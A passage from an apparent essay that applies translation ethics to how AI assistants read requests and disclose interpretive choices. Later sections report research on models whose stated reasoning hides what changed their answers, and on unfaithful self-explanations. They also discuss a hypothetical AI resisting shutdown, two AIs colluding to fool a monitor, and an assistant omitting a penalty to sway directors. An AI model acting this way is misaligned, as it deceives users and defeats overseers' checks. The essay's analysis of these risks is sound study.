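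These models would require different disclosures. Suppose a client wants a translator to soften a rude letter from a supplier. Under an ethics of service, the translator can do so without comment because the client asked for it. Under an ethics of representation, the translator should refuse, or at least mark the softened passages for anyone who will rely on the letter. If the aim is communication, the answer depends on whether the softer wording prevents a quarrel or hides one that the two companies need to have. A norm-based ethics comes closest to Nord's 1991 claim, since the translator owes an explanation to readers who would expect the translation to keep the rudeness.

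Chesterman concluded that the models were incompatible in several respects and suited different situations. He therefore started instead from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that a practice such as medicine has its own standards of excellence, which its members should want to live up to. From this he developed an ethics of professional commitment, with a "Hieronymic" oath for translators like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. The name comes from the Latin for Jerome, the Bible translator. Nord had wondered in 1991 whether translators needed a Magna Carta to consult when in doubt, and the oath is a modest version of one. Translators who took the oath would promise, among other things, not to represent their source texts unfairly, to be honest about the limits of their competence, and to tell clients about unresolved problems.

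The promise about unresolved problems covers less than Nord's principle, because a translator who has confidently settled an ambiguity the wrong way has no unresolved problem to report. The American Translators Association's *code of ethics commentary* (2020) has a similar scope. It advises that a footnote or a note to the client is sometimes the best solution for a term the translator can't resolve. It also treats some changes as wrong in themselves. Translators shouldn't "clean up" objectionable language, and the advice doesn't suggest that a footnote would make this acceptable.

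When these duties conflict, current language models mostly default to representing the source text faithfully. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six languages, using scenarios in which a translator can't satisfy all the ethical approaches in translation studies at once. It also tested whether models could follow a particular approach at the expense of the others when told to, and they varied in how well they did so. The results were hard to score, both automatically and by hand. That isn't surprising, because a judge who believes in service would mark the softened letter differently from one who believes in representation.

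If most users expect a faithful translation, a model that translates faithfully by default has less to explain. Disclosure then matters most when something makes the model depart from that default. For example, a business might instruct its customer-service assistant to keep every message polite. The assistant could then turn an angry Portuguese complaint into a mild English one, and neither the customer nor the staff would know why the other side seemed so unreasonable.

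But the default doesn't determine which reading a model will choose. A translator of John 1:5 who wants only to represent the source faithfully still has two meanings to choose from. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, make the same point about ethical principles in general. ETHICA-MT also tested only translation, so it doesn't show what assistants prioritize when they shorten reports or book meetings.

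### Speaking in one's own voice

Interpreters have a particular reason to make clear when they are speaking for themselves. They usually speak in the first person, so when a patient says in Spanish "My chest hurts", the interpreter says "My chest hurts" in English. If the interpreter then says "I didn't understand", the doctor will naturally think that the patient is confused.

In its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care says that interpreters who need an explanation should first tell everyone, "I, the interpreter, did not understand". The council placed this rule under accuracy, whose aim is that each party should know precisely what the other said. An interpreter who translated every word correctly could still fail at this if the listeners couldn't tell whose words they were hearing.

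NCIHC's later draft guidance, *Prompts and Examples*, extends the idea. Interpreters should tell all participants what was said in any side conversation. They should correct their own errors openly, after considering how much the error matters and whether this is the right moment. When a misunderstanding arises, they should let the participants work it out themselves instead of settling it for them. Interpreters hired by an insurance company should tell everyone in the room who employs them, which is one answer to the worry about mercenaries.

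Assistants also write in other people's voices. If an assistant inserts "I have taken March to be the date of the sale" into the board paper, the directors will think the user made this assumption. The comment belongs in the assistant's reply to the user, who can correct the paper before anyone else sees it.

But the directors won't see that reply. If the paper contains only the decisions, they also need to know this. A title such as "Decisions for the board", with a reference to the full report, would be enough. An assistant that thinks only about the user could be open in the conversation and still produce a document that misleads its readers.

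The interpreters' rule on correcting errors is useful in long tasks. Suppose an assistant has told the user that it will condense every section, then halfway through finds a company template that allows only decisions to be included. The assistant may be right to change its plan, but it should tell the user. Otherwise the user will rely on a statement that is no longer true.

### How much to tell the user

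A disclosure rule for AI assistants follows fairly naturally from these practices, though no translation theorist has written one. An assistant needn't mention a choice that any user would expect. It should add one line about the choice when a reasonable user might have meant something else. If the choice would be hard to undo, it should tell the user before acting.

| The choice | What the assistant tells the user | With the board report |
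|---|---|---|
| Any user would expect it, and it is easy to undo | Nothing | It keeps the report's spelling of the directors' names |
| A reasonable user might have meant otherwise | One line, delivered with the work | "This covers every section. I can cut it to the decisions instead." |
| It would be costly to undo | Its reading, before it acts | "I'm ready to email the condensed version to all nine directors. Shall I send it?" |

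Nord's test of expectations explains why an assistant sometimes says nothing about its reading and sometimes adds a line. Sometimes it should speak up before acting, because a note helps only people who can still do something about it. A reader who dislikes Berger and Nord's John 1:5 can open another Bible, but a note can't undo an email that nine directors have already read.

How hard a choice is to undo should take priority over how expected it is, so an assistant told to "Pay Sam the usual" should still show the name and amount before paying.

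In a useful disclosure, the assistant identifies the reading it chose, the alternative and, if it isn't obvious, how to get the alternative. "I made some assumptions about what the board needs" includes none of this. Reasons are worth including when the user can check them. If the assistant adds that it followed the format of last quarter's board paper, the user can reply that the new chair wants something different. A general remark about what boards tend to prefer would add little.

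Telling the user beforehand how the assistant reads the request resembles a clarifying question, but it is easier to answer because the user only has to approve or object. It can go wrong if the assistant treats silence as approval. "I'll send this at three unless you object" is fine only if the user will see it in time to object. If the action can't be undone and the user hasn't replied, the assistant should usually wait, unless waiting would do more harm.

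An assistant should disclose a choice more often when the user can't inspect it. Take the user who wanted to tell the landlord they were furious about the boiler. If the assistant drafts a firm but polite email in English, the user can easily see that the anger is gone, so a note would add little. But if the email is in Polish because the landlord reads nothing else, and the user can't read Polish, the assistant should mention that it toned the message down.

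An assistant should also tell the user whenever it has failed to follow an instruction, whatever the user might have expected. If the user asked for a two-page paper with every section included and the result runs to three pages, the assistant should say so, even though the user will probably notice. If it instead left out two sections to fit the limit, it should say that too, because the user is much less likely to notice missing sections in a paper of the right length.

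Developers could test whether an assistant follows such a rule with a method that Asscher and Musolesi propose for professional ethics. In their example, an AI legal adviser learns from a client about a threat to somebody else. They would present a series of nearly identical cases in which the threat grows step by step, to find the point at which the adviser breaks confidentiality. For disclosure, a tester could vary how many people will receive an email, or whether the user can read its language, and record when the assistant starts to mention which reading it chose. Asscher and Musolesi add that the evaluator has to choose the standard for comparison, so the test would measure how far the assistant departs from somebody's opinion of how much it should disclose.

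### When notes get in the way

The obvious objection is that each added note makes users less likely to read the others. If an assistant lists twenty choices and a hurried user reads three at random, the user has only a 15% chance of seeing the one that matters. A single note about that choice would have been more useful.

Hospitals have had this problem with prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drugs. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were sensible, because the software often warned about risks that didn't matter for the patient. But doctors who keep dismissing unhelpful warnings may come to dismiss a helpful one. The figures don't carry over to an assistant's notes, but users who see many unhelpful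 notes might also start to ignore the helpful ones.

The graded rule reduces this problem by leaving out notes on choices that any user would expect. It may not be enough, because developers have an incentive to add notes. Users will complain when an assistant silently makes a mistake, but few will complain about an unnecessary note. Pym described translators who stay literal so that nobody can blame them, and an assistant that notes everything avoids blame in much the same way.

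Putting the most consequential choice first helps, and so does grouping the minor ones, as in "I also standardised the dates and headings." The assistant could also keep a complete list of changes that the user can open. The list would be useful in a dispute, but most people won't read it, so it can't replace a line about the most consequential choice. Readers may have skipped Berger and Nord's preface in the same way. Nord writes that the critic of Mark 2:28 didn't know what the Greek phrase had meant at the time, so the explanation probably belonged next to the verse.

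The assistant should also add fewer notes as it and the user get used to each other. After a user has accepted three board papers in the same format, they expect that format, and a fourth explanation would only annoy them. The assistant needs to explain again if it changes the format, or if a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier papers takes over from the user.

### Can a model report its own reading?

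A more serious objection is that a model's explanation of its choice may be wrong. Asscher and Musolesi describe the internal decision-making of such systems as "largely opaque". The explanation is more text from the same model, and the process that produced it may differ from the one that produced the work.

Experiments have found that a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

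Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, did not match what the researchers had observed inside the model.

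Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, and neither tested notes about how a model had read a request. Newer models may report on themselves more accurately, but it would be unwise to rely on an assistant's account of its motives without evidence that it is correct. Suppose an assistant cut the report to the decisions because a stored note describes the user as busy, but it tells the user that boards prefer short papers. The user might argue with it about boards, and the assistant would go on shortening everything else they ask for because of the stored note.

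An assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the work instead of its own motives. The truth of "This version covers only the decisions" doesn't depend on what went on inside the model, and the user can check it against the paper. Reasons can also be useful if the user can check them. Readers can test Nord's argument about concrete language against other passages in the Bible, so it hardly matters whether that argument actually led her and Berger to their version of John 1:5. Likewise, "last quarter's paper had this format" is worth telling a user who can open that paper, even if something else determined the assistant's choice.

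An assistant can also describe its work falsely, for example by reporting that it covered every section when it left out the seventh. A second program could catch this by comparing the list of sections with the paper, which is much easier than finding out why the model preferred one reading to another. But this kind of check won't add a note the assistant left out. An assistant that sees only one reading of "Cut this down for the board" can describe its paper accurately without mentioning that the user might have meant something else.

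## Where does the comparison with translation fail?

A translator usually starts from a finished text, but a user may make a request with only a vague sense that something is missing. Advice on working out what someone meant is less useful when they haven't yet decided what they want.

### When there is nothing finished to translate

Librarians had this problem long before AI assistants existed. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes how reference librarians find out what a visitor wants. Taylor thought a question develops through four levels. It begins as a "visceral" need, perhaps only a dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. It becomes a "conscious" need when they can describe it to themselves in a rambling way, and a "formalized" need when they can state it clearly. The "compromised" need is the question they ask the librarian,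 adjusted to what they think the library can supply.

If Taylor was right, a request is already a kind of translation, and sometimes a bad one. One visitor asked for an address from a directory but needed a search on moulds. Another asked whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up looking for information on rat repellents. Answering either request literally would have helped nobody. Taylor wrote that the librarian "becomes a translator" when restating a need to suit the library's files, but the librarian first has to help the visitor work back from the compromised question to the need behind it.

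Most of the librarians Taylor interviewed thought it was critical to ask why the visitor wanted the information, because people who can't define what they want can often explain what they need it for. This supports the skopos theorists' emphasis on purpose. It also supports asking open questions such as "What will the board do with this?" The evidence is thin, though. Pikas (2007) points out in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* that Taylor's article doesn't explain how he chose the librarians or analysed the interviews, and that the four levels came from his earlier work.

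*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) built on Taylor's idea, arguing that people look for information because of an "anomalous state of knowledge", a gap or muddle in what they know, and usually can't specify what would resolve it. Search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched the query, as if the query described the ideal document. But a query comes from what the searcher doesn't know, unlike a document, which sets out what its author knows. In their design study, Belkin and colleagues judged that ordinary matching would suit only 2 of 35 people.

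Matching a document to a query resembles looking for an equivalent in translation, and it fails for a similar reason when the query is muddled. Oddy wrote a program that let people search without a query. It showed them documents and used their reactions to revise its model of what interested them.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to assistants. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and dislikes the formal draft, but can't say what tone would be better. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The user realises only then that they want a restrained essay that still reveals something personal. A translator working from a finished essay would already have its tone as a guide.

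Kim and colleagues trained models with simulated users whose wishes became more specific during the conversation. A simulated user who wanted a poem about a pet couldn't answer "What type of pet?" until the model had suggested or shown a cat. The trained models uncovered about 10% more of these wishes than the best alternatives did, and their conversations were 32% shorter. In a separate study, 75 people used the models for writing tasks, and those with a trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner.

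Kim and colleagues instructed two untrained models to help users discover what they wanted, and the results show why the form of help matters. The Llama model mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The Qwen model offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The researchers designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions, so these scores don't show how common such people are among real users.

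The calculation in favour of asking about the board report assumed that the user knew which version they wanted. If they don't, asking is much less useful, and the assistant might do better to show them the first half-page of each version. But showing them options also influences what they come to want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their simulation leaves it out because its users can discover only wishes they already had. Nord's rule that the client decides the purpose protects the client less when the purpose came from the assistant.

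### A user who can answer

An assistant can usually ask the user what a request means. Nord and Berger had to argue about John 1:5 from the habits of biblical authors because they couldn't ask whoever wrote it. Translators' methods for reconstructing an absent author's intentions therefore matter less for an assistant, and one that develops an elaborate theory of what the user "really" wants often wastes effort.

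The user's presence also changes who must work to understand. Gutt holds that readers of a close translation must learn about the original author's world to recover the original meaning. A user who doesn't understand the assistant's reply can say so, and can also correct the assistant when it misreads the request, which a dead author can't do.

This is a difference between users and authors more than between users and clients. Translators' clients are usually alive too, and they can be just as busy or poorly informed as users. The person available to answer also may not know what is needed. A librarian in Taylor's study described researchers who came to the library as messengers for a vice president, often without knowing why their boss wanted the information. The librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the messenger. An assistant working overnight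 is in the same position as the translator, because it has nobody to ask until morning.

### Work that acts on the world

A translator delivers a text, and somebody else usually decides what to do with it. An editor may query a strange sentence, or a lawyer may notice a doubtful clause before the client signs. When an assistant cancels a subscription or sends an email, a misreading may take effect before anyone can catch it. Later corrections, such as a translator's revised edition, are therefore less useful to an assistant.

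Checking the result against the request may not reveal the harm either. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the largest meeting room for the board, and the assistant moves another team's job interviews to make space. The booking matches the request and serves its purpose, so neither an equivalence theorist nor a skopos theorist would find fault with it. Even Nord's principle of loyalty covers only the author, client and reader, and the job candidates are none of these. Anthropic's constitution is more helpful here because it asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people it isn't working for.

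Translating a text and acting on a request can both harm bystanders, so the difference is one of degree. A mistranslated bushfire warning, for example, can kill people. But translation theorists had little reason to discuss bystanders, so an assistant that can act needs rules about them from outside translation theory.

### One default for everyone

Different translators often make different choices. *Translation as a Decision Process* (Levý, 2012; first published in 1967) compares translating to chess, because each choice affects the ones that follow. Levý's example is the title of Bertolt Brecht's play *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan*. "Mensch" can mean a man or a woman, and Levý thought English had no word with the same range and style. A translator who chooses "man" or "woman" has also begun to decide how to interpret the main character. Published English titles have used "good woman", "good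 person" and "good soul". A reader who sees two of these titles can tell that the German left the translator a choice.

A model may interpret an unclear phrase the same way for nearly all its users, so they have no second version to compare. Google Translate, for example, used to call doctors "he" by default.

Suppose 70% of the people who write "Cut this down for the board" want the whole report condensed and 30% want only the decisions. A model that always condenses will satisfy 700 people in every 1,000. Now suppose each person is instead matched at random with a human editor, and 70% of the editors always condense while 30% always select the decisions. On average, about 580 people would be satisfied (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), fewer than with the model's single default.

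However, the model fails the same 300 people every time. If one of them makes ten such requests without ever explaining further, the model will produce the wrong version all ten times, and the editors only about seven times. If these people have something in common, such as working for small charities, the default puts that whole group at a disadvantage.

Small harms also add up. If a silent guess wastes two minutes in one request out of a hundred, hardly anyone will complain, but over a million requests it wastes about 333 hours. The rule that an assistant may stay silent when little is at stake therefore works better for a single request than as a developer's policy. But a developer who discovers a bad default can change it for everybody, whereas nobody can correct all human translators at once.

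Levý thought translators tend to be pessimists, choosing a solution that will be acceptable even if readers react badly. For example, a French translator of "not a little embarrassed" can keep the understatement and risk annoying purists, who may think it sounds English. The translator can also write "très embarrassé" ("very embarrassed"), which is plainer but safe. A developer could choose defaults in the same spirit. Condensing the report and adding a note serves most people and lets the rest get the other version with one more message.

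### Alignment as translation

Some writers have compared translation with AI alignment as a whole, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives an early, mathematical version of this comparison. It considers an agent that has adopted a better model of the world but whose goals still refer to the old one. If a function U gives the value of each state in the old model, and a function φ matches each state in the new model to one in the old, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a state s in the new model by the old standards. The hard part is finding a suitable φ, which the paper tries to do by comparing the structure of the two models.

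In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that translating between human and machine abstractions is the central problem of alignment. He reasoned that as computing power and information become cheaper, software will approach a perfect model of the physical world. It might predict the movement of every molecule without any concept of a tree or a cat, because it wouldn't need one to make predictions. But people express what they want in terms of trees and cats, so someone or something has to translate between those terms and the software's.

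Wentworth compared the possible methods to ways of translating English into Korean. People can translate by hand, as programmers do when they turn a wish into code, and better tools would help as a dictionary does. They can teach by example, pointing at a tree and saying "tree", but Korean speakers who don't know this is a language lesson may learn something else. They can pay for correct translations, but then they need a way to recognise one. Or they can have the AI learn to translate, which leaves them only the instruction "please learn this language" to get across. If the AI misunderstands that instruction, the later lessons won't work.

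One reader replied that all these methods reduce the amount of translation needed, but none supplies the first translation. Wentworth agreed.

The same reader doubted that translation was the central problem. If mistranslation were the main danger, people could make AI systems act slowly and reversibly, and switch off any that misunderstood. The reader guessed that this would remove about 95% of the problems, and worried more about a system that pursues a goal and stops people from pressing the off switch. Wentworth answered that the remaining 5% could contain most of the risk, because rare errors are the ones that testing misses. His example was asking an AI "what would you say if you wanted to convey X?" instead of "what should I say if I want to convey X?" The answers might be nearly identical until a case came up where the difference was disastrous.

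Another reader asked why an AI would model the world in terms of molecules when people think at many levels at once. This objection looks stronger now that language models, which learn from human writing, can easily discuss oak trees. Wentworth replied that an AI's higher-level concepts should match ours only where the structure of the world leads both AIs and people to them. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts will translate into another's. It presents this translation problem as a form of Quine's indeterminacy, but also cites ample evidence that people and AI systems arrive at similar concepts.

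*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* distinguishes getting human ideas into a cruder model from translating between people and a system whose concepts are far beyond theirs. It predicts that better models will mostly solve the first problem, and compares the second to translating between a rat's view of the world and a person's. It also repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI may understand what people meant and still pursue something else. Translation theory offers little help with that, because it mostly assumes the translator is trying to do the job.

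A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes alignment as translation in both directions. A person and an AI have different information and interests, so they need a shared model in which a plan looks good to both. The essay predicts that people will do more of the learning as AI systems come to know more than they do, and argues that it is largely a mistake to treat alignment as weaker humans overseeing stronger machines. However, this argument sets aside deception and bargaining power, which users can't ignore because an AI that explains its own plan is interpreting for itself, and the user may have no other interpreter.

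### When nobody can check the translation

In the same year as Wentworth's argument, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed translation itself as a test problem. In his example, a model is trained on plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. No text exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it presumably knows enough to translate between them, but it isn't clear how to train it to translate as well as it can.

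Human ratings won't work, because people who don't know Klingon can't tell which of two English versions is correct. They may reward the one that sounds better. Christiano also considered a debate between two models over whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". Each could cite passages containing the word, but every passage would be only weak evidence and would contain other words whose meaning was also in dispute.

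A commenter suggested having each model write a whole dictionary and a judge decide which was more useful for understanding a random passage. Christiano replied that, with some changes, this became his own tentative proposal, in which a helper model explains Klingon well enough for a person to predict the next word of a text. He called this a "vague hope", partly because the helper might just supply the predictions without explaining the language.

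Most requests are easier to check than this. For example, a user can check the claim "This version covers every section" against the board paper. Christiano's problem arises when a model relies on knowledge that no person has, as when it reports an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. Suppose the user had asked for a "safe" plan. The assistant can say that it took "safe" to mean a low risk of bankruptcy, and the user can confirm that they meant this. But the user can't tell whether the assistant used that meaning to choose the plan, even if the plan succeeds, since risky plans sometimes succeed too.

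Back-translation may not reliably show whether an AI has followed instructions. One of Wentworth's readers imagined an AI that follows a person's instructions in a game while a second AI watches and reports what the first did. Both would be rewarded if the report matched the instructions. The reader suspected that the first AI would eventually just write the instructions down somewhere for the second to copy.

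Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since built a related round trip. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activity, but the description can still contain false claims, as *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes. The commentary also warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions could teach them to satisfy the reader. The method is progress on Christiano's problem, but users still can't take such a description as proof that a model understood them.

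### Is translation theory needed at all?

A sceptic might argue that an assistant never needed translation theory. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers work out unstated meanings, or implicatures, by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. Decision theory explains when a question is worth asking. Together they seem to cover both parts of the earlier calculation about the board report, working out the likely readings and deciding whether to ask. In these terms, a skopos is just a goal, and Pym's risk is the chance of a bad outcome. Levý himself borrowed from game theory to describe translation.

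Gutt made a similar argument from within translation studies. He used relevance theory, a successor to Grice's account, in which hearers weigh the effort of understanding something against what they gain from it. One of his examples is a novel that describes the sky as "the grey of Guiseley sandstone". The German scholar Wolfram Wilss thought the decision to keep the place name depended on the readers' interests, and concluded that each type of text, or even each text, might need its own theory of equivalence. Gutt objected that this would defeat the purpose of having a theory. He thought translators needed only one principle, under which they would keep the name if their readers would gain enough from it to justify the effort. In his view, translators' other rules were applications of this principle. *The Emergence of Relevance Theory as a Theoretical Framework for Bible Translation* (Smith,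 2020) reports that the proposal divided Bible translators.

A 1992 review of Gutt's book called his argument "not altogether convincing", because "it all depends on what one wants to understand". Gutt wanted to explain how communication succeeds, and he states that his account is "not normative", meaning it doesn't tell translators what to do. But an assistant needs to know what to do, including when successful communication would mislead somebody.

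Suppose a user wants the board to accept a supplier's offer and asks an assistant for a summary that makes the offer attractive. The supplier's letter emphasizes a penalty for late payment, but the assistant leaves the penalty out. The directors understand every sentence and approve the offer, as the user hoped. Pragmatics, the study of how people convey meaning in context, can explain why the directors assumed that there was no penalty. Decision theory can show that the summary was the best choice for the user, or a bad one if the directors' interests count too, but it doesn't determine whose interests to count. Nord's principle of loyalty does determine this, because it entitles the supplier, the user and the directors to expect that the assistant won't betray them.

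The sceptic can rightly reply that these duties belong to ethics in general, and that lawyers and accountants have similar ones. The job candidates who lost their interview room also show that Nord's list of people is too short for an assistant. But translators have long worked for readers who can't consult the original and so can't see that anyone made a choice. They have developed ways to account for their choices, such as prefaces, bracketed additions and notes on doubtful passages. Grice's theory and decision theory don't include such a practice, though somebody could use them to develop one.

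Gutt himself recommends some of this. He advises translators to explain their aims to their audience, and warns that readers who don't know the source language can't spot certain misunderstandings unless the translator alerts them. But he recommends it because it helps communication succeed, whereas Nord thinks translators owe it to their readers. The directors would be content with the summary of the supplier's offer because they don't know about the penalty, and under Nord's principle their not knowing is a reason to tell them.
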